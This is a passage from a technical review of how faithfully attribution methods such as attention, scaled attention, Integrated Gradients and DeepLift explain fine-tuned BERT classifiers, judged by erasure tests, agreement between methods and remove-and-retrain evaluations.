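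They also measured preferences for particular tokens. On the dataset of different punctuation marks, the average preference for positions was lower with ModernBERT, the newer model, than with BERT (0.06 against 0.30), but the average preference for particular marks was higher (0.29 against 0.19).

These numbers reflect the biases of both the method and the network. A network trained on random labels might respond more strongly to its first position, and a method that highlighted that position would then be correct. But the methods differed from one another on the same networks, so at least some of the bias must come from the methods. The design also magnifies small biases, because when no token matters, even a tiny bias can determine which token ranks highest.

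A second experiment used real sentences, and the classifiers recognised texts about causes and effects almost perfectly. Kamp and colleagues put three sentences in all six orders, so that the strongest evidence appeared equally often at the beginning, middle and end. BERT's explanations still gave slightly more weight to the last sentence, especially for texts without causal language. ModernBERT's position bias on those texts was close to zero, at 0.01 to 0.03. In ordinary use, position bias may therefore matter most when a text contains no strong evidence.

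The usual erasure tests could not detect the problem. On the random punctuation, sufficiency and comprehensiveness were close to zero for every method, including the plain gradient, whose attributions depended strongly on token position. When no token affects the prediction, a method gets the same scores whichever tokens it ranks highest.

### What agreement can and cannot show

A developer faced with conflicting explanations might trust whichever tokens several methods agree on. Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021), in *Order in the Court*, and in a longer version the following year, argued that agreement is poor evidence of correctness. Jain and Wallace had counted attention's low agreement with gradients against it. Neely and colleagues found that on a transformer the other methods didn't agree with one another either. The table gives Kendall's τ from the 2022 version:

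| Pair of methods | DistilBERT, SST | DistilBERT, IMDB | LSTM, SST | LSTM, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention and IG | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Attention and DeepLift | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| IG and DeepLift | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| LIME and IG | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.65 |

"Attention" means rollout on DistilBERT and the raw weights on the LSTM.

Neely and colleagues prefer to drop the requirement that good explanations agree. Under that requirement, at most one of these methods could be good on DistilBERT, and the table does not show which. The words of a text may have several faithful rankings. For instance, when two words in a pair of sentences contradict each other, it is unclear which should rank first.

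Kendall's τ also exaggerates disagreement, because it counts every pair of tokens, including the unimportant ones. One of their examples is the SST sentence "technically, the film is about as interesting as an insurance commercial". All the methods except IG highlighted "technically", and the heatmaps look fairly similar, but the average τ was 0.01.

Settings can matter as much as the choice of method. Neely and colleagues gave LIME 250 sampled versions of each text in 2021 and 1,000 in 2022. LIME's agreement with IG on the LSTM rose from 0.25 to 0.65 on IMDB and fell from 0.62 to 0.50 on SST, while agreement between IG and DeepLift stayed the same.

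High agreement between methods doesn't prove they are right, since two methods can make the same mistake. Neely and colleagues thought this unlikely for methods with mostly unrelated algorithms, but the five main methods are not that independent. For example, scaled attention starts from the same weights as attention, so agreement between those two adds little evidence. Combining methods doesn't seem to help much. When Chrysostomou and Aletras averaged the scores of six methods into one ranking, the combined ranking did worse than the best single method.

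The experiments with random labels offer some support for distrusting an outlier. In all six combinations of dataset and model, the method whose positional bias differed most from the others' also had the strongest bias. This is partly a matter of arithmetic, because if most methods select positions fairly evenly, any method with a strong bias will be far from the rest.

In 2021, Neely and colleagues advised practitioners to check agreement among as many methods as possible. In 2022, they instead advised trying several methods and having people judge whether the explanations match human intuition, which tests plausibility rather than faithfulness.

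### Choosing a method for each text

Chrysostomou and Aletras proposed a more direct solution in *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models*: let the classifier decide. For each text, their procedure has four steps:

1. Score the tokens with each of six methods (the five main ones and LIME).
2. Take the top tokens from each ranking as a candidate rationale, usually 20% of the text.
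3. Mask each candidate in turn and measure how far the classifier's output moves.
4. Keep the candidate that moves it most.

They tested this on SST, news topics, questions about a passage and abstracts of medical trials, using BERT or a close relative. The table compares the best single method for each dataset with a choice for each text, using the normalised scores in which higher is better:

| Score | SST | News topics | Passage questions | Medical trials |
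|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness, best single method | 0.54 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.80 |
| Comprehensiveness, chosen per text | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.84 |
| Sufficiency, best single method | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| Sufficiency, chosen per text | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.38 |

The gains in comprehensiveness support the idea that different texts need different methods less strongly than they appear to, because the procedure selects by almost the same quantity that comprehensiveness measures. One of the four measures of change that Chrysostomou and Aletras tried is the fall in the predicted class's probability, which is comprehensiveness before clipping and normalisation. Their main results use the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which also grows as that probability falls, and the two measures gave nearly the same scores.

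When the procedure selects by the fall in probability, it can't lose on comprehensiveness. If $c_{im}$ is the comprehensiveness of method $m$ on text $i$, then for any $n$ texts

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_m c_{im}\;\ge\;\max_m\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}c_{im}$$

The left side takes the best method for each text, and the right side takes the best method overall. A gap between them would appear even if all six rankings were random. If their scores were independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, each ranking would average 0.5, but the best of the six for each text would average 0.86. Applying the same selection step to six random rankings would therefore be a useful control.

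Sufficiency is a fairer test because the procedure doesn't use it to choose a method. By this measure, choosing a method for each text beat the best single method only on news topics and did worse on the other three datasets. This is weak evidence that the best method changes from text to text.

The procedure could still be useful because a developer rarely knows in advance which method is best. Choosing per text gave significantly higher sufficiency than a fixed method in 18 of 24 comparisons, so it mostly avoids the bad choices. It also finds words whose removal changes the output, whichever method suggested them. However, it requires running all six methods and then running the classifier again for every candidate.

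The result also depends on which methods are in the pool. On the medical abstracts, leaving out scaled attention lowered comprehensiveness from 0.84 to 0.70, below the 0.80 that the best single method reached.

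## How the methods score against random rankings on fine-tuned BERT

The 2022 study of out-of-domain settings by Chrysostomou and Aletras has the fullest comparison of the five methods on ordinary BERT classifiers. It mainly examines how explanations hold up on unfamiliar kinds of text, but it also compares every method with a random ranking on text like the training data.

BERT-base was fine-tuned separately on six sets of reviews: films (SST and IMDB), restaurants (Yelp), and three Amazon product categories. The Amazon classifiers label reviews as negative, neutral or positive, and the others use only negative and positive. Each table cell gives normalised sufficiency, then normalised comprehensiveness. Higher is better for both.

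| Dataset | Random | Attention | Scaled attention | InputXGrad | IG | DeepLift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.38 / 0.19 | 0.42 / 0.22 | 0.51 / 0.39 | 0.40 / 0.26 | 0.41 / 0.26 | 0.42 / 0.25 |
| IMDB | 0.32 / 0.16 | 0.46 / 0.31 | 0.55 / 0.48 | 0.36 / 0.23 | 0.36 / 0.24 | 0.36 / 0.25 |
| Yelp | 0.23 / 0.12 | 0.31 / 0.14 | 0.32 / 0.20 | 0.24 / 0.15 | 0.25 / 0.16 | 0.29 / 0.16 |
| Digital music | 0.34 / 0.13 | 0.34 / 0.14 | 0.56 / 0.32 | 0.41 / 0.16 | 0.39 / 0.17 | 0.31 / 0.10 |
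| Pantry goods | 0.25 / 0.20 | 0.36 / 0.31 | 0.46 / 0.42 | 0.28 / 0.25 | 0.27 / 0.25 | 0.19 / 0.15 |
| Musical instruments | 0.16 / 0.26 | 0.18 / 0.26 | 0.34 / 0.52 | 0.18 / 0.28 | 0.17 / 0.29 | 0.21 / 0.29 |
| Average | 0.28 / 0.18 | 0.35 / 0.23 | 0.46 / 0.39 | 0.31 / 0.22 | 0.31 / 0.23 | 0.30 / 0.20 |

Scaled attention comes first in all 12 comparisons, though on Yelp it beats raw attention by only 0.01 in sufficiency. On average, it scores about 0.2 above random on both measures, while the other four methods score only 0.02 to 0.07 above random.

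DeepLift does worse than random on digital music and pantry goods in both sufficiency and comprehensiveness, but it has the second-highest sufficiency on musical instruments. Attention only equals random in sufficiency on digital music and in comprehensiveness on musical instruments.

Chrysostomou and Aletras trained each classifier five times and report the spread of its F1 scores, but not of the faithfulness scores. The test sets contain between 1,821 and 38,000 reviews, so chance differences between texts should mostly average out. Differences between training runs could still affect the scores, so I would not read anything into a gap of 0.01 or 0.02.

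The Amazon data are also very lopsided. About 94% of the digital music reviews are positive, as are 88% of the pantry reviews and 87% of the instrument reviews. Normalised scores can be unreliable when a classifier leans towards one class, and the classifiers trained on these data may do so. DeepLift's two failures are on the digital music and pantry reviews, the two most lopsided datasets, but it does fine on the instrument reviews, which are nearly as lopsided as the pantry reviews.

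### Attention's irrelevant top token

Rationale length has a large effect that the averages don't show. This table gives comprehensiveness at each length, averaged over the six datasets. The last row is an estimate that assumes the published averages divide the sum over four lengths by five, as the SST figures suggested.

| Tokens removed | Random | Attention | Scaled attention | InputXGrad | IG | DeepLift |
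|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| 10% | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| 20% | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| 50% (estimated) | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.58 |

At 2%, attention and DeepLift both do worse than random. At 20%, attention ranks second and DeepLift is slightly ahead of random. A developer who wants to show users only the most important word therefore has good reason to avoid both, but attention is a reasonable choice for highlighting a fifth of the text.

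Attention does most strikingly worse than random on SST, where removing its top 2% of tokens gives a comprehensiveness of 0.00, compared with 0.11 for random tokens and 0.29 for scaled attention. In an average SST sentence, 2% is less than one token, which the code presumably rounds up to one. If so, the token that attention ranks highest almost never matters to the prediction.

My guess is that this token is usually a full stop or a special token, such as the separator BERT adds at the end of a text. Most SST sentences end in a full stop, and removing it should rarely change the sentiment. Chrysostomou and Aletras follow Jain and colleagues in scoring attention, and Jain and colleagues leave out special tokens, which would make punctuation more likely. But neither paper reports which tokens attention ranks first.

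The other datasets fit the guess only partly. For digital music and musical instruments, 2% is also about one token, and attention again does worse than random (0.04 against 0.09, and 0.05 against 0.16). On the much longer IMDB reviews, one wasted token would leave about four useful ones, and attention beats random by 0.14 to 0.05. Pantry reviews don't fit, because they are nearly as short as SST sentences and attention still beats random by 0.19 to 0.11. For the guess to hold there too, the classifiers would have to differ in where they put their largest attention weight.

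Scaled attention uses the same weights, so its much better score on SST must come from the gradients. One would expect this if the top token were a full stop, because changing its weight would hardly affect the output. Its gradient would then be small, and the full stop would drop down the ranking.

Sufficiency is not very informative when few tokens are kept. On Yelp, keeping 2% of the tokens gives a score of 0.12 or 0.13 for every ranking, including the random one, probably because three tokens are too few to classify a restaurant review. At 20%, the average score over the six datasets is 0.63 for scaled attention, 0.44 for attention, and 0.32 for the random ranking.

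### Text from later periods

Deployed classifiers are used on text written after their training data. In *On the Impact of Temporal Concept Drift on Model Explanations*, Zhao, Chrysostomou and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations remain faithful on such text. They fine-tuned BERT-base on the older part of six datasets, then scored explanations on texts from the same period and from two later ones. For FactCheck, which contains stories labelled as truthful or misinformation, the training data end in May 2019, and the later periods run to May 2020 and July 2021.

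They report each score as a ratio to the random baseline. These are the comprehensiveness ratios for the training period and the latest period:

| Dataset | Scaled attention | Attention | DeepLift |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 2.95 → 3.08 | 2.18 → 2.51 | 1.36 → 1.41 |
| X-FACT (truth of short claims) | 1.64 → 1.58 | 1.02 → 0.92 | 1.04 → 1.00 |
| FactCheck | 2.85 → 1.06 | 2.67 → 1.18 | 1.52 → 0.83 |
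| Digital music | 2.71 → 2.52 | 1.93 → 1.63 | 1.55 → 1.10 |
| Pantry goods | 2.14 → 2.12 | 1.68 → 1.58 | 1.03 → 0.96 |
| Yelp | 2.52 → 2.27 | 1.76 → 1.60 | 1.34 → 1.31 |

Scaled attention's performance changes little over time on most datasets. On Yelp, its ratio is at least 2.16 in every period on both measures, compared with 1.60 to 1.76 for attention. InputXGrad and IG do about as well as attention, with ratios of 1.37 to 1.69.

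Zhao and colleagues write that scaled attention beats random by a large margin in all settings, but their figures for FactCheck contradict this. On that dataset, scaled attention's comprehensiveness ratio falls from 2.85 to 0.99 in the first of the two later periods and is 1.06 in the second, slightly below attention's ratio in both. The classifier's F1 score barely changed (71.1, then 70.6 and 73.5), so a developer tracking only F1 would not have noticed the drop. The ratio could also have fallen because random rankings improved, but the paper doesn't give the raw scores needed to check.

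They also conclude that DeepLift generally fails to beat random on later text. This is true for sufficiency, where it beats random only on Yelp. But for comprehensiveness, DeepLift scores above random in 7 of the 12 later tests and below random in 3.

The same study contains something close to a repeat of the earlier one. Besides splitting the data by date, Zhao and colleagues trained classifiers on a random mix of all periods, and two of their datasets are the Amazon music and pantry reviews that Chrysostomou and Aletras used. Here are the ratios to random from both studies, with the 2022 out-of-domain study first in each pair:

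| Dataset and method | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Music, scaled attention | 1.65, 3.19 | 2.46, 1.61 |
| Music, attention | 1.00, 2.97 | 1.08, 1.45 |
| Music, DeepLift | 0.91, 1.81 | 0.77, 1.16 |
| Pantry, scaled attention | 1.84, 2.40 | 2.10, 1.99 |
| Pantry, attention | 1.44, 1.03 | 1.55, 1.08 |
| Pantry, DeepLift | 0.76, 0.97 | 0.75, 0.94 |

These differences are large for two studies from the same university that used the same kind of classifier. On digital music, attention is no better than random at sufficiency in one study and nearly three times as good as random in the other. The studies split the data somewhat differently, but their F1 scores are almost the same (70.6 and 71.4).

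The top and bottom of the order are more stable, with scaled attention the best of the five methods and DeepLift the worst in both studies, on both datasets and by both measures. But on digital music, DeepLift scores below random in one study and well above it in the other, so it is safer to conclude from these data that DeepLift ranks last than that it is worse than random.

### Classifiers trained for better explanations

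Li and colleagues changed the classifier instead of the attribution method. They suspected that explanations are often unfaithful because the network is too sensitive to tiny changes in its input, so they added three things to the training of BERT:

- They searched for the small change to the embeddings that would alter the output most, and penalised the network for that alteration.
- They penalised large gradients of the training loss with respect to the input.
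- They masked the tokens with the lowest IG scores and trained the network's attention, on both the full and the masked text, to resemble the IG scores.

The first two make the network more robust, and the third uses explanations to guide it. Training takes 2.1 times as long, and F1 scores stay within two points of those for ordinary BERT. The table averages the scores over the same six review datasets:

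| Ranking | Sufficiency, ordinary BERT | Sufficiency, new training | Comprehensiveness, ordinary BERT | Comprehensiveness, new training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Attention | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Scaled attention | 0.46 | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.60 |
| InputXGrad | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| IG | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| DeepLift | 0.30 | 0.77 | 0.20 | 0.51 |

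DeepLift goes from last place in both columns for ordinary BERT to a close second. On SST, it beats scaled attention in sufficiency, 0.71 to 0.68.

Li and colleagues evidently took their figures for ordinary BERT from Chrysostomou and Aletras, so the figures are not a replication. All 72 match to the second decimal, which new training runs would not produce. The two sets of scores also use different rationale lengths, since Li and colleagues average over 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens.

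Part of the rise in sufficiency comes from the classifier. On musical instruments, the random ranking's sufficiency rises from 0.16 to 0.52, so the new classifier keeps much of its confidence on almost any fragment of a review. The scores may also be close to their maximum. No sufficiency score in the paper exceeds 0.83, and many are 0.81 or 0.82. This would happen if the sum over five lengths was divided by six, which would cap scores at about 0.83. In that case, both leading methods are close to perfect on several datasets and the test can't separate them.

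The comprehensiveness results are more convincing. DeepLift's score more than doubled while the random score fell slightly, so the new classifiers are not simply more sensitive to word deletion.

Li and colleagues also removed parts of the training to see which mattered. Removing the two robustness terms lowered DeepLift's sufficiency on SST from 0.71 to 0.42 and its comprehensiveness from 0.52 to 0.17. Removing the explanation-guided part lowered them only to 0.64 and 0.44. So most of DeepLift's improvement depends on making the network smoother. This makes some sense, because in a smooth network the slope at one point is a better guide to the effect of a larger change.

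But the same argument applies to InputXGrad, which gained far less. I find this hard to reconcile with the idea that the DeepLift code of the time was nearly equivalent to InputXGrad on BERT, because smoothing the network should then have helped both methods about equally. Perhaps the code reduced each token's 768 scores to one differently for each method. Neither paper describes this step for DeepLift.

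Earlier, in *Enjoy the Salience* (2021), Chrysostomou and Aletras trained BERT's attention to stay close to scores from TextRank, an algorithm that finds keywords from which words occur near each other. Chrysostomou's doctoral thesis, *Model Interpretability for Natural Language Processing Applications*, reports the results as the share of tokens one must remove, in ranked order, before the predicted label changes. On SST, the share fell from 0.55 to 0.42 for attention and from 0.57 to 0.48 for scaled attention. Of 20 combinations of dataset and method, 19 improved significantly, while attention on news topics worsened from 0.43 to 0.53.

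The thesis gives only one random score per dataset and does not report a separate score for the retrained classifiers. Some of the improvement could therefore come from these classifiers changing their labels more easily, regardless of which words are removed.

### Why scaled attention might lead

Scaled attention wins most of these comparisons, often by a wide margin. This may be because it identifies the words BERT uses, but there are several other possible explanations, and looking at how the score is calculated helps in assessing them.

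In one attention head of the last layer, the classification token receives the sum $o=\sum_i\alpha_i v_i$, where $v_i$ is the value vector of token $i$. The slope of the output with respect to one weight is then

$$\frac{\partial\hat y}{\partial\alpha_i}=v_i\cdot\frac{\partial\hat y}{\partial o}$$

and multiplying by the weight gives

$$\alpha_i\,\frac{\partial\hat y}{\partial\alpha_i}=(\alpha_i v_i)\cdot\frac{\partial\hat y}{\partial o}$$

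Scaled attention has the same form as InputXGrad, but uses the token's contribution to the last layer, $\alpha_i v_i$, in place of its embedding. It therefore includes the value vectors, which raw attention ignores. Its gradient passes through only the end of the last layer, while InputXGrad's passes through all 12 layers, where the distortions from attention and layer normalisation can build up.

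Removing the top 20% of tokens by scaled attention on IMDB gives a comprehensiveness of 0.73, compared with 0.16 for random tokens. That result would be hard to get if positions in the last layer had lost their connection to the original words. Vectors in that layer do mix information from many tokens, but this seems to be less of a problem for scaled attention on these classifiers than the arguments about heatmaps suggested.

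Unlike the raw weights, scaled attention is specific to a class, which the erasure tests favor. Ranking "painfully" first in a positive review doesn't increase comprehensiveness, even if the word strongly affects the output in the other direction. This could explain why scaled attention beats raw attention, but not why it beats InputXGrad, IG and DeepLift, which also use the predicted class and give signed scores when summed.

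InputXGrad, Integrated Gradients and DeepLift need a rule for combining the 768 numbers they produce per token into one score. Chrysostomou and Aletras don't state their rule in the 2022 paper, but their near-random InputXGrad scores look more like those Atanasova and colleagues got by taking the mean than those they got by taking the norm.

Li and colleagues' results also hint at this. Scaled attention's sufficiency on SST was 0.68 when they guided training with IG scores based on the norm, but 0.47 when they used the mean. Scaled attention's own calculation largely avoids the problem because it uses only 12 numbers per token, one for each head. Its lead over the gradient methods might be much smaller if those methods used norms.

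**The choice of test.** The thesis also contains results for ordinary classifiers that don't show the same lead. This table gives the share of tokens removed before the label changes, so lower is better. The models are BERT for SST, news and tweets, and close relatives of BERT for the other two:

| Ranking | SST | News topics | Medical trials | Passage questions | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
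| Random | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| Attention | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Scaled attention | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| InputXGrad | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| IG | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.50 |

Raw attention beats scaled attention on three datasets, ties on one and loses on one. These scores use BERT's own attention, so the extra attention layer in the 2021 task-scaling experiments isn't the reason. Ranking a full stop first hurts attention less in this test, because it wastes only one removal, about 6% of an average SST sentence, whereas it ruins the score of a one-token rationale. But this alone can't explain why attention does better, because scaled attention also had higher comprehensiveness at 10 and 20% on SST.

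Both attention methods still beat InputXGrad and IG on most of these datasets, so the advantage of attention-based scores over the gradient methods holds up better under the change of test than the advantage of scaling does. However, in their study of choosing a method for each text, Chrysostomou and Aletras found that LIME, which is not one of the five methods, gave more comprehensive rationales than scaled attention for questions about a passage.

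The results for ordinary BERT classifiers in this section all come from one research group at the University of Sheffield, so a mistake or an unusual choice in its code could have affected several papers at once. Li and colleagues, at a different institution, also found that scaled attention did better than attention, InputXGrad and IG. But they measured this on specially trained classifiers and followed the Sheffield group's set-up closely.

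The group's 2024 comparison, by Zhao and Aletras, gives some reason for caution. On SST, its comprehensiveness ratios for attention and scaled attention were within 0.01 of each other for all four models, and IG beat both with BERT. In the 2022 table, the corresponding ratios for BERT were 1.16 for attention, 1.37 for IG and 2.05 for scaled attention. Scaled attention multiplies the attention weights by gradients, which can be positive or negative, so it should usually rank tokens differently from attention alone, as it clearly did in 2022. The two studies may therefore have computed it differently. Running both versions of the code on the same trained classifier and comparing the rankings would show whether they did.

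## Whether deleting words is a fair test

Almost all the scores so far come from deleting words and rerunning the classifier. Researchers fine-tune the classifier on whole reviews, then test it on fragments such as "A ode to bad behavior" or five words scattered through a 240-token review. These fragments are out-of-distribution, because the training data contained nothing like them. When the classifier's confidence falls, the reason may be that an important word was deleted or that the classifier is bad at broken text.

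### Missing evidence or broken text

The usual version of the objection is that when a classifier's confidence falls after words are deleted, nobody can tell whether it fell because those words mattered or because the classifier wasn't trained on text with gaps. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, find this version too weak. They argue that for one trained classifier, the cause is clear, because the output changed when the words were removed. A classifier that coped better with gaps would be a different classifier with different training data.

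Their own argument is that people expect a token's score to reflect what the classifier learned from its training data. But on inputs unlike that data, the output depends partly on chance factors, such as the random starting values of the weights.

Suppose someone trains BERT to label single words as positive or negative, then explains each prediction by replacing the word with the mask token. Every explanation uses the output for a lone mask token, which never occurs in the training data. One training run might give the mask token a 0.5 probability of being positive, and another 0.9. If both runs give "superb" 0.95, the word's importance is 0.45 in the first run and 0.05 in the second, although both learned the same thing about "superb".

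Comparing a method with a random ranking partly controls for the effect of unnatural text on the model. Both rankings delete the same number of tokens, so any effect that depends only on that number is present in both scores. But the effect may also depend on which tokens are missing. A ranking that puts function words first could leave stranger text than one that puts adjectives first, and some of its comprehensiveness score could come from that strangeness.

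### Five ways to remove a word

Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing a token:

- hide it from the attention layers, so that no other token can draw on it
- replace it with the mask token
- cut it out, which shortens the text
- replace its embedding with zeros
- fill the gap with words that a language model rates as likely, and average the predictions

They fine-tuned ten copies each of BERT-base and RoBERTa-base on SST and on SNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another. They then removed the same random 20, 50 or 80% of tokens in each of the five ways and measured accuracy. All five versions of a text are missing the same words, so any difference in accuracy comes from how the words were removed.

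The two best ways to remove tokens were hiding them from attention and replacing them with the mask token. For BERT on SST, accuracy fell by up to 10.45 points more with all-zero embeddings than with the mask token. For RoBERTa on SST, it fell by up to 4.72 points more when tokens were cut out than when they were hidden. Replacing tokens with likely words, the most elaborate method, was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method.

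The poor result for zeros matters for the normalised scores on BERT. Chrysostomou and Aletras divide by the null difference, which they measure on an all-zero input. If BERT responds erratically to zeros, the denominator will be erratic too. All rankings of the same text share that denominator so, apart from the effect of clipping, it doesn't favour one method on a single text. But it does change how much each text counts in the average.

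### Getting the classifier used to gaps

Researchers can also train the classifier on text with missing words, so that such text is no longer unfamiliar. For every training text, Hase and colleagues added a copy that kept a random 5, 10, 20 or 50% of its tokens and had the same label. A classifier can learn from these copies how probable each label is given the remaining words. Researchers who use erasure tests roughly assume that the classifier can already estimate this.

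This masking-aware fine-tuning lowered accuracy on ordinary text by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets. On SNLI, it raised BERT's accuracy on text with words removed by up to 22.9 points, and how the words were removed made almost no difference, although with 80% of tokens gone, hiding them still gave accuracy 2.23 points higher than replacing them with zeros. However, the fine-tuning produces a new classifier, so it can't help explain one that is already in use.

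Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, propose a fix that needs much less computation and leaves the original model unchanged. It is meant to correct missingness bias, a systematic shift in predictions towards some class when parts of the input are missing. In one of their examples, a network correctly finds a tumour in a brain scan, then switches to "healthy" when they black out irrelevant parts of the image, although the tumour is still visible.

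They measure the bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class. If $p_c$ is the share of complete inputs that the model assigns to class $c$, and $q_c$ is the share after random deletions, then

$$\text{bias}=\sum_c q_c\,\ln\frac{q_c}{p_c}$$

If a sentiment classifier labels 50% of complete reviews as positive but 80% of reviews with words deleted, the bias is 0.19. If the two percentages are the same, the bias is 0.

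A bias above zero doesn't prove that the model is confused. Suppose 87% of reviews are positive, as in the musical instrument data, and a classifier labels complete reviews in the same proportions. With no words left, the best prediction is always "positive", which gives a bias of 0.14. The measure can also be too low, since wrong switches in opposite directions cancel out.

To correct the bias, Sridhar and colleagues multiply the model's logits $z$ by a small matrix and add a constant to each:

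$$z_{\text{corrected}}=Wz+b$$

The correction's parameters, $W$ and $b$, are fitted so that the corrected output for an input with missing features matches the class that the model predicted for the complete input. Every local optimum of this fitting problem is also a global optimum, so standard training methods converge to the best correction of this form. A separate correction is recommended for each share of missing features, because the bias varies with that share.

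On brain scans, explanations from LIME and the related method SHAP had better sufficiency after the correction. The text experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general language model, on medical exam questions. None of these experiments involved a fine-tuned BERT or the five main methods.

The correction also can't always change how two attribution methods rank on a text. Suppose the classifier has a single logit and the two methods give rationales of the same length. Both rationales get the same correction, so if it multiplies the logit by a positive number, the rationale with the higher logit before the correction still has the higher logit after it. The correction can change average scores but not the order of these two rationales, whereas masking-aware fine-tuning can change both.

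### Searching for the best rationale

If the goal is to do well on sufficiency and comprehensiveness, a program can skip attribution and search for the tokens that score best. Hase and colleagues tried several ways of doing this. The simplest, random search, draws many random sets of tokens, runs the classifier on each and keeps the one that scores best. A random ranking, by contrast, is drawn only once, with no feedback.

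The paper's best method, parallel local search, starts from ten random sets, makes small changes to each and keeps the changes that improve the score. Each explanation was typically limited to 1,000 passes through the network, and the same limit applied to LIME and IG. IG is the only one of the five main methods that appears in the paper's main results.

The table gives scores in percentage points for BERT on SNLI and on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage. Sufficiency is in its original form here, so lower is better and values can be negative.

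| Dataset and method | Sufficiency, ordinary BERT | Sufficiency, masking-aware BERT | Comprehensiveness, ordinary BERT | Comprehensiveness, masking-aware BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, IG | 43.8 | 32.9 | 34.0 | 43.2 |
| SNLI, LIME | 20.0 | 27.1 | 82.2 | 75.3 |
| SNLI, random search | −1.5 | 15.4 | 87.4 | 84.6 |
| SNLI, local search | −1.7 | 14.2 | 88.0 | 86.2 |
| BoolQ, IG | 20.8 | 9.1 | 16.8 | 12.2 |
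| BoolQ, LIME | 2.2 | −1.6 | 52.0 | 36.3 |
| BoolQ, random search | −0.6 | −2.5 | 55.8 | 31.6 |
| BoolQ, local search | −1.2 | −3.5 | 72.8 | 47.8 |

Even random search beats IG in all 20 comparisons on the five datasets in the main results. These comparisons are unfair to IG because the searches optimise what the test measures, as does choosing a method for each text. The searches also return a separate set of tokens for each length rather than a ranking.

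Hase and colleagues probably also used a weak version of IG. They explained probabilities and summed the attributions over the embedding's dimensions. They used the mask token as the reference, and with that reference, explaining logits worked better than explaining probabilities for finding planted words.

With masking-aware training, local search's lead over IG shrinks in all ten combinations of dataset and measure. On SNLI, its lead in sufficiency falls from 45 points to 19. In an ordinary BERT, the searches seem partly to find odd fragments that happen to push its confidence towards 0 or 1. Hase and colleagues give a similar explanation for why scores are often worse on the masking-aware classifiers, and warn against preferring ordinary classifiers because they look easier to explain.

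### Masking words and retraining

Another way to avoid unfamiliar text is to remove the top-ranked words from the whole dataset and train a new classifier on what is left. If the words were important, the new classifier should perform worse than one trained after random deletions. This approach comes from computer vision, where it is called ROAR, for "remove and retrain".

*Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) points out a weakness in testing explanations by deleting words. In the review "The movie is great. I really liked it.", a method may correctly find that the classifier relies on "great". But a new classifier trained without "great" can learn to use "liked" and do just as well, so the method appears to have failed.

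Recursive ROAR repeats the attribution at every step. It masks the top 10% of tokens, retrains, scores the remaining tokens with the new classifier, masks another 10%, and so on. If a word such as "liked" has become important after retraining, a faithful method should rank it highly. On artificial data with four interchangeable features, Recursive ROAR removed features in the ideal order, but the original ROAR did not.

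The summary score compares two curves of performance against the share of masked tokens, one for random masking and one for the explanation method. It is the area between the two curves divided by the area between the random curve and a flat line at the performance with every token masked, so random masking scores 0. Suppose accuracy at 0, 50 and 100% masked is 90, 80 and 50% for random masking and 90, 60 and 50% for the method. The first area is 10 and the second is 25, so the method scores 40%.

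Madsen and colleagues tested LSTMs and RoBERTa-base on eight datasets, with five training runs each. They included attention only for the LSTMs, which have a single attention layer that gives each token one weight. RoBERTa has many heads in many layers and no agreed way of combining them, so their results can't settle how attention compares with gradients in a transformer. They did not test scaled attention or DeepLift. Here are their scores on five of the datasets, in per cent:

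| Dataset | LSTM, attention | LSTM, InputXGrad | LSTM, IG | RoBERTa, gradient norm | RoBERTa, InputXGrad | RoBERTa, IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 15.7 | 28.0 | 37.8 | 26.1 | 18.6 | 32.9 |
| IMDB | 29.8 | 28.4 | 32.5 | 25.4 | 16.9 | 35.1 |
| SNLI | 36.5 | −10.7 | −13.9 | 50.7 | 41.0 | 56.7 |
| Diabetes | 66.5 | 33.7 | 11.4 | 57.9 | 53.4 | 26.1 |
| Artificial stories (bAbI-3) | 77.7 | 53.9 | 25.9 | 34.0 | 22.4 | −27.9 |

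No method scores best on every dataset and model. With RoBERTa, Integrated Gradients (IG) scores best on SNLI and both sets of film reviews, but worse than random masking on the artificial stories. With an LSTM, IG scores well below random on SNLI. Attention does well with LSTMs on most datasets, which fits the 2019 finding that an LSTM's attention weights help a simpler classifier.

IG and InputXGrad differ clearly on RoBERTa, although they were nearly identical in tests on BERT with an all-zero reference. A likely reason is that Madsen and colleagues apply IG to the identity of each word, so the path should shrink only the word embeddings and not the position embeddings. The norm of the plain gradient beats InputXGrad on all eight datasets with RoBERTa.

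Masking can give away the correct label to a retrained classifier, because the attributions explain that label. If a method masks "bad" only in negative reviews, any remaining "bad" is a sign of a positive review, and the retrained classifier can learn this. Madsen and colleagues argue that such leaks can make a method look worse than it is, but never better.

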